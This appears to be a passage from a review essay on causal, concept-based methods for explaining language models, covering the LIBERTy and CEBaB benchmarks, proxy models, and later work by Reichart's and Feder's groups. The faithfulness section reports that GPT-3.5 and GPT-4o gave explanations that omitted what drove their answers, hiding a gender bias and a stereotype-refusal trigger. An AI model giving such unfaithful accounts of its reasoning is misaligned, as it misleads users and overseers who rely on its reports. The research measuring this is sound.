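| Counterfactuals from a prompted language model | 0.30–0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching, encoder trained on the task's label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values (the 2022 baseline) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder trained with ChatGPT's counterfactuals | 0.52 | not tested | not tested |
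| LEACE (disease task only) | not tested | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Generated counterfactuals, which had ranked first, now rank behind every matching method. The best method is now matching with an encoder trained to predict the task's own label, which had done no better than a random choice on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues write that their matching results follow the 2023 trends, but the two studies disagree sharply on this method. Toker and colleagues also left out the matching method that did best in 2023.

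The new leader, a matching method, uses a DeBERTa trained on the task as its encoder, and much of its advantage comes from explaining models that resemble that encoder. Its error is 0.16 when the explained model is also a DeBERTa trained on the task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next best method has an error of 0.52. For Llama, its average error over the three tasks is about the same as that of untrained encoders. On the job applications, generated counterfactuals explained GPT-4o with the lowest error of any method, 0.43. The case for using this kind of matching to explain a large commercial model is therefore much weaker than the overall averages suggest.

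LEACE erases a concept from the model's representation. Erasure made sense in only one setting, where the concept was a symptom that could be absent, and LEACE did badly there. The paper's appendix describes fitting the erasure on the model's final layer and applying it at the "embedding layer". If that means the input embeddings, the test removed the wrong directions and LEACE is worth testing again.

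### Why did generated counterfactuals fall behind?

The reversal does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem depends on an assumption that can fail. Suppose the true effect of gender on a prediction is 0.30 and that of age is 0.25. If a language model changes an applicant's gender but always leaves the education unchanged, it may miss a third of gender's effect and estimate it as 0.20. Age then ranks above gender, and averaging over more applicants will not correct the error because it is always in the same direction. The theorem concerns averages, so the relevant scores are those for ranking concepts across a whole dataset. Generated counterfactuals scored 0.77 on workplace violence, 0.60 on job applications and 0.48 on diseases.

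Toker and colleagues blame this kind of error. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the counterfactuals, was not given the equations and had to guess what else each change would affect. They argue that generation looked good on CEBaB because language models and crowdworkers both make small edits to an existing text, so the benchmark tested how well a model imitates human editing. This explanation fits the 2023 result, in which T5 performed best after being trained on human edits.

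Two of LIBERTy's results fit less well with the idea that unknown knock-on changes were the main problem. If they were, telling Gemini which concepts are mediators should have helped. According to the text, this prompt worked best, but in the results table it ranks behind two of the three alternatives, with an error of 0.57 against 0.54 for the best. The main experiments used this prompt, but a gap of 0.03 is too small to explain the reversal. Generation also did worst on the disease task, with an error of 0.67, even though five of the seven symptoms there affect no other symptom, so there are no knock-on changes to guess for those five.

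Differences in how the texts were written may matter as much. Gemini edits a text, whereas GPT-4o writes the reference version from scratch. In a published example, removing mild weakness from a patient's post also moved three other symptoms into the paragraph about the patient's job and added a sentence about how fulfilling that job is. These extra changes count towards the measured effect of weakness. Gemini's lighter edits may often leave the prediction exactly as it was, and a difference of zero has no sign to compare with the reference. That would explain why generation got only 10% of the comparisons right for Llama on the disease task, when random guessing would get about half. So methods may score better on LIBERTy if they reproduce GPT-4o's way of writing, much as methods that reproduce human editing scored better on CEBaB.

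### Does GPT-4o ignore race?

LIBERTy also measures how strongly each model reacts to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models react much less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. But GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they explained, and the claim does not hold for race in the violence task.

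| Model | Race, violence task | Race, job applications | Gender, job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.350 | 0.715 | 0.432 |
| T5 | 0.421 | 0.742 | 0.398 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.691 | 0.522 | 0.361 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.224 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.417 | 0.208 |
| Effect in the equations | 0.484 | 0.636 | 0.369 |

GPT-4o's reaction to race in the violence task (0.724) is the strongest of the five models and well above the effect in the equations. This does not show that GPT-4o is racially biased, because the prompt lists race among factors "known to be linked" to violence. In the equations, race also influences a nurse's department, and GPT-4o reacts to department more strongly than to anything else in that task (1.203). Much of its reaction to race may therefore pass through department, and the paper does not separate the direct effect from the indirect one.

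The low figures don't show that the models were deliberately trained to ignore a concept. GPT-4o reacts about as weakly to certificates (0.227) and volunteering (0.251) as to gender in the job applications, and presumably nobody trained it to ignore certificates. Llama's sensitivity in the violence task is between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, so it barely responds to any of them. Testing the explanation would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

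### How far can the results be trusted?

An obvious objection to LIBERTy is that its causal graphs are invented. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation has to describe the model, not the world, so the graph only needs to produce precise interventions. This is a good answer for measuring effects on these texts, but it doesn't show whether the method that performs best under one set of equations would also perform best under another, or on texts whose causal structure is unknown.

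They also defend the synthetic text, arguing that language models write a growing share of the text that other models process. Thirteen annotators rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility and found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. Some of the effects measured on job applications therefore belong to concepts that a reader could not find. In a later study from the group, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had three newer models, including Gemini 2 Flash, name the concepts behind their own classifications. The models named similar concepts to one another on structured synthetic tasks, which included LIBERTy's disease texts, but different ones on natural text. Synthetic benchmarks may therefore make models look more alike than they are.

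Matching has a further advantage in LIBERTy because its candidates come from the same equations and the same writer as the test texts. Toker and colleagues give this shared process as a reason for its steady performance. The advantage is partly realistic, since a hospital or employer explaining a model on its own documents would often have similar candidates. But a shared source can't fully explain matching's performance, because CEBaB's candidates came from the same website as its test reviews and matching still did worse there. When Gat and colleagues tested matching on tweets and allowed only candidates about other subjects, their best matching method had an error of 0.59, against 0.39 for generation. GPT-4 wrote the reference versions in that test, which may have helped generation.

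Temperature zero is also a restriction, since people usually run language models with some randomness. Toker and colleagues mention two alternatives: averaging over several counterfactuals or controlling the random choices during generation. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), one method of controlling these choices builds a particular bias into the counterfactuals. Averaging avoids this bias but requires many more texts.

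The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also date from 2024. A current model might write much better counterfactuals, so the low scores for generation are best read as a result about Gemini 1.5 Pro. Better counterfactuals would still not settle which concepts should change together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises another method because it changes one concept while leaving correlated ones alone, which can produce inconsistent texts. The paper's own tests compare naturally occurring cases that may differ in several features at once.

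In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind CEBaB to newer models without a causal graph. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real user prompts, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour recurs over 30 answers. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. An explanation is good if it helps someone predict such results.

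Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activations. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour, and none of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were from the conversation alone. The researchers also checked one tool's output for statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found them in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. Each question concerns one exact edit, so nobody has to decide what the true counterfactual would have been. But the answer covers only that edit, whereas CEBaB and LIBERTy are meant to measure the effect of a concept however a writer expresses it.

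## How far has the work shaped the field, and what have Reichart's students done?

In 2021 Feder, Reichart and eleven other researchers wrote a survey of causal inference for people who work on language, published in TACL the next year as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2022). They wrote it to bring together research that was scattered across several disciplines and had no shared definitions or benchmark datasets. Feder is listed first, but the names are alphabetical within two groups, and a footnote gives all thirteen equal credit.

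Feder, Keith and colleagues divide the subject in two. In the first half, text helps to answer a causal question about the world. Their example is an online forum where users can display a male or female icon, and posts with the female icon get fewer likes. The forum wants to know whether the icon is the cause. Users with the female icon may write about different topics, and topics affect likes, so the confounder is in the text. In other studies, the text is the treatment (does a polite complaint get a faster answer?) or the outcome (does a new policy change what people write?).

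The second half uses causal ideas to make language models more robust, fair and interpretable. Its example is a classifier that reads diagnoses from medical records. It does worse on records from hospitals outside its training data, because it has learned to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting.

The part on interpretation treats an explanation as a comparison between a model's prediction for a text and its prediction for the counterfactual text. This is easier in one respect than causal inference about the world, because anyone with access to a model can run it again on another input, whereas nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without the drug. The researcher still has to obtain the counterfactual text or a substitute for it.

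Several of the same people organised the First Workshop on Causal Inference and NLP in 2021 at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. The ACL Anthology's *Uri Shalit* page lists the survey's first five authors on the proceedings. Feder also helped organise a tutorial on causality for NLP at EMNLP 2022.

Researchers still use the survey. For example, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) refers readers to it for the literature on using text to improve causal estimates. The survey covers that literature in its first half, but most of Reichart's work on explanation belongs to the second. Research that builds on CEBaB is a better guide to the influence of his explanation work.

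### A second model that imitates the first

The most direct continuation, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), came from Stanford. Four of its five authors had worked on CEBaB, but Reichart and Feder were not involved. Its method trains a second model, the proxy, to agree with the explained model on the original texts and to predict what that model would do on counterfactual ones. *CausaLM* also trains a second model, but nothing in its training makes that model agree with the one being explained.

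In the simpler version, the proxy receives a review followed by a special marker that stands for a change, such as making the food bad. Training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

L = d( N(x), P(x) ) + d( N(x′), P(x, food → bad) )

N is the model being explained, P the proxy, x the original review and x′ an edited review in which the food is bad. The function d measures how far two sets of predictions differ. The second term matters most because the proxy never receives x′ and has to learn from x and the marker alone how N would respond to the edit. After training, the proxy can explain new reviews without any counterfactual texts.

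The other version reserves part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept. To represent the food as bad, the researcher replaces the food part with the one from any review that describes bad food, then lets the proxy finish its computation. Training makes the proxy's output match N's output on the edited review, which forces the proxy to store its information about the food in that part.

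The lowest Euclidean error of any earlier method in explaining BERT on CEBaB was 0.74. Both proxies reduced it to 0.45 when trained on the human-written edits. The simpler version's error was 0.63 when trained on cheaper pairs, made by matching each review to another with the right aspect labels. The extra data alone doesn't account for the gain, because an older method given the same human edits only improved from 0.74 to 0.73.

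The proxies also predicted the star ratings about as well as the models they imitated, so Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original. The explanation would then describe the model actually in use. This works best for people who can choose which model to deploy, which outside auditors cannot do.

Gat and colleagues acknowledged that the method was effective but said that having to train a separate explainer for each model was a major disadvantage. An auditor comparing ten models would need ten proxies but could use one set of counterfactual texts for all of them. Wu and colleagues also started each proxy from the explained model's own weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their main models. Wu and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well a proxy would work for a model that outsiders can only query.

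In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3 write counterfactual reviews and ran the model being explained on them, a year before Gat and colleagues did this with ChatGPT. With human edits as examples in its prompt, GPT-3 had an error of 0.43 in explaining GPT-2, against 0.41 for the second kind of proxy. For an LSTM, an older type of network, GPT-3 did better than the proxy (0.49 against 0.54). Gat and colleagues added the theory of order-faithfulness, instructions based on a causal graph, and a faster matching method.

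### Checking the reasons a model gives

Researchers outside Reichart's circle have used concept effects to check whether language models' explanations of their own answers are true. In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

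To test this systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept was changed or removed. They then collected 50 answers to each version from the model being tested. A concept's causal effect is the distance between the model's answers before and after the change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its "explanation-implied effect" is how often the model's explanations present it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts, which is close to 1 if the model mostly mentions the concepts that affect its answers.

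One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. The figures for GPT-4o were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation between these columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses data from the other questions to estimate each score. GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question couldn't be decided and gave the ambiguity as its reason. But when the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often picked the man who was asking for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a refusal to stereotype, which the explanation left out, so an unfaithful explanation can hide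 a safety measure as well as a bias.

Over 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Over 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty is too large to conclude that GPT-3.5, the weakest model, gave the most faithful explanations. On the bias questions, its 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00, and GPT-4o's runs from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models also date from 2024 or earlier. The individual cases are more convincing than the ranking. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept did, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

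Matton and colleagues cite CEBaB for measuring effects on individual questions, and Gat and colleagues for using a language model to write the counterfactuals. Unlike LIBERTy, Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change while the others stay fixed. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to know which parts of the question affected the answer, and changing a person's gender in the question need not change their education. The assumption causes problems when two concepts carry the same information. If a question reveals someone's gender twice, removing one mention may change nothing, and gender will look unimportant. They acknowledge that their method can fail with correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once.

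Miles Turpin and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, when they showed that models' explanations can hide what drove their answers. CEBaB and its successor supplied part of the method for measuring this problem.

### What began elsewhere

Other groups were developing causal methods for explaining language models at the same time. When *CausaLM* appeared in May 2020, Feder and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one earlier use of a causal framework to explain models, a paper that Jesse Vig and colleagues had released the month before. Vig's group studied gender bias in GPT-2 using causal mediation analysis, which locates an effect inside the network. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then kept the prompt but set a single neuron or attention head to the value it would have had if the prompt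 had mentioned a man. If the probabilities shifted, that component carried some of the bias.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues published amnesic probing a few days after *CausaLM*. They used INLP to remove a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's representations and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. Amnesic probing has a similar aim to *CausaLM*, but it edits an existing model without specifying confounders to preserve.

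Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular procedure. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one of its internal states holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but replaces that state with the one it computes for 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 12, which is 9 + 3. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the hypothesis fits.

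Causal abstraction and mediation analysis have influenced mechanistic interpretability more than Reichart's work has. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes them as two strands of the work on interventions inside networks. Mechanistic researchers use activation patching and causal tracing to find the components responsible for a behaviour, and both methods follow the same logic as Vig's experiment.

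Reichart therefore can't be credited with starting the causal explanation of language models or defining the causal concept effect. His group's contribution is estimating the effects of concepts in whole texts, using a causal graph to show which other concepts might confound them, and testing those estimates against measured effects. The group shared the testing work with Geiger, Wu and Christopher Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote CEBaB. The second kind of causal proxy model combines CEBaB's data with Geiger's method of swapping internal states.

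### Feder's group in Jerusalem

Amir Feder has carried the causal approach furthest beyond the Technion. According to a biography for the 2023 talk *Causally-driven ML for Text*, Feder did a doctorate there under Reichart and worked closely with Uri Shalit. Feder then became a postdoc with the statistician David Blei at Columbia University and held a visiting position at Google Research. Feder now has a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and supervises Omri Feldman's doctorate there, according to Feldman's personal page.

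The work with Blei was more about robustness than explanation. Google Research's *Amir Feder* page lists a 2023 paper on classifiers that predict diagnoses from clinical notes and may learn patterns specific to particular caregivers. The method simulates how another caregiver would have written each note and trains the classifier on those versions too. This improved accuracy on data unlike the training set.

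With the Jerusalem group, Feder has moved towards the other half of the survey, the effects of text on people. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social scientist who wants to know what makes a comment at a town meeting seem civil, and so needs versions of a comment that differ in one quality. The method produces them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally has a recognisable meaning. Strengthening one feature while the model writes gives a text with more of the corresponding quality.

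This steering is imprecise, so the texts will also differ in other ways. The usual remedy is to control for everything else in the text with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. But the embedding also records the feature under study. A good embedding predicts almost perfectly which texts have the feature, so no texts with the feature are similar enough to texts without it to compare. Feldman and colleagues therefore predict each number in the embedding from the presence of the feature and subtract the prediction. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the two groups of texts still differ in other respects after the adjustment and L is how sharply the outcome responds to those differences.

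The subtraction can attribute one feature's effect to another. Suppose that steering comments to be more polite also makes them longer, 120 words on average instead of 80, and that readers prefer longer comments. Subtracting each group's average leaves only a comment's length relative to its group. A polite comment of 120 words then counts as equal in length to a rude one of 80, so the benefit of the extra 40 words is counted as an effect of politeness. The theorem allows for this, since δ would be large.

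The experiments can't show how serious the problem is. Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts with three language models but simulated the readers' responses. In the simulations, the adjusted estimates were much closer to the true effect than estimates that controlled for the full embedding. However, the simulated responses depended on the adjusted embeddings, which no longer contained any average difference in length. A trial with human readers would be a harder test.

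### Calderon on preferences and judges

Nitay Calderon is a doctoral candidate at the Technion, advised by Reichart, according to Calderon's personal page. Calderon and Yair Gat contributed equally to the 2023 paper on generated counterfactuals, and Calderon also co-authored LIBERTy. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* won an award for the best paper on interpretability at NAACL 2025, another of the field's main conferences.

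Developers train and test language models by having people, or other models, choose the better of two answers. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) use concept-based explanation to study which concepts drive these choices. A language model proposes concepts that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones and scores each answer on them. A regression then estimates each concept's weight, split into a part shared by all subject areas and a part specific to each. For instance, clarity might matter everywhere, while caution matters mainly in medical advice.

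Calderon and colleagues explained twelve sources of preferences, including people, models acting as judges, and the reward models used in training, across eight subject areas. Their regression predicted choices better than the methods they compared it with, but its weights are correlational. If clear answers also tend to be accurate, the regression may attribute to clarity a preference that is really for accuracy.

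Their two practical tests partly answer this. When they told a language model which concepts a judge appeared to favour, the judge consistently preferred the answers the model then wrote. Judges also predicted human preferences better when their prompts listed the concepts that explained those preferences. The first test is a kind of intervention, since they changed the answers and observed the judge's response. It shows that the concepts are useful together, but doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

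The group also relies on language models to label texts, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to justify this. The test needs at least three human annotators and a modest set of examples that they have all labelled. Researchers leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper than a human. If it passes for at least half of the annotators, researchers may use it in place of human annotators.

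Across ten datasets and six language models, some models passed the test on some tasks, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. The prompt also affected the results. The test is statistical and does not identify causes. A model that favours long answers can pass if the human annotators favour them too, and the result won't show whether either chose an answer because of its length.
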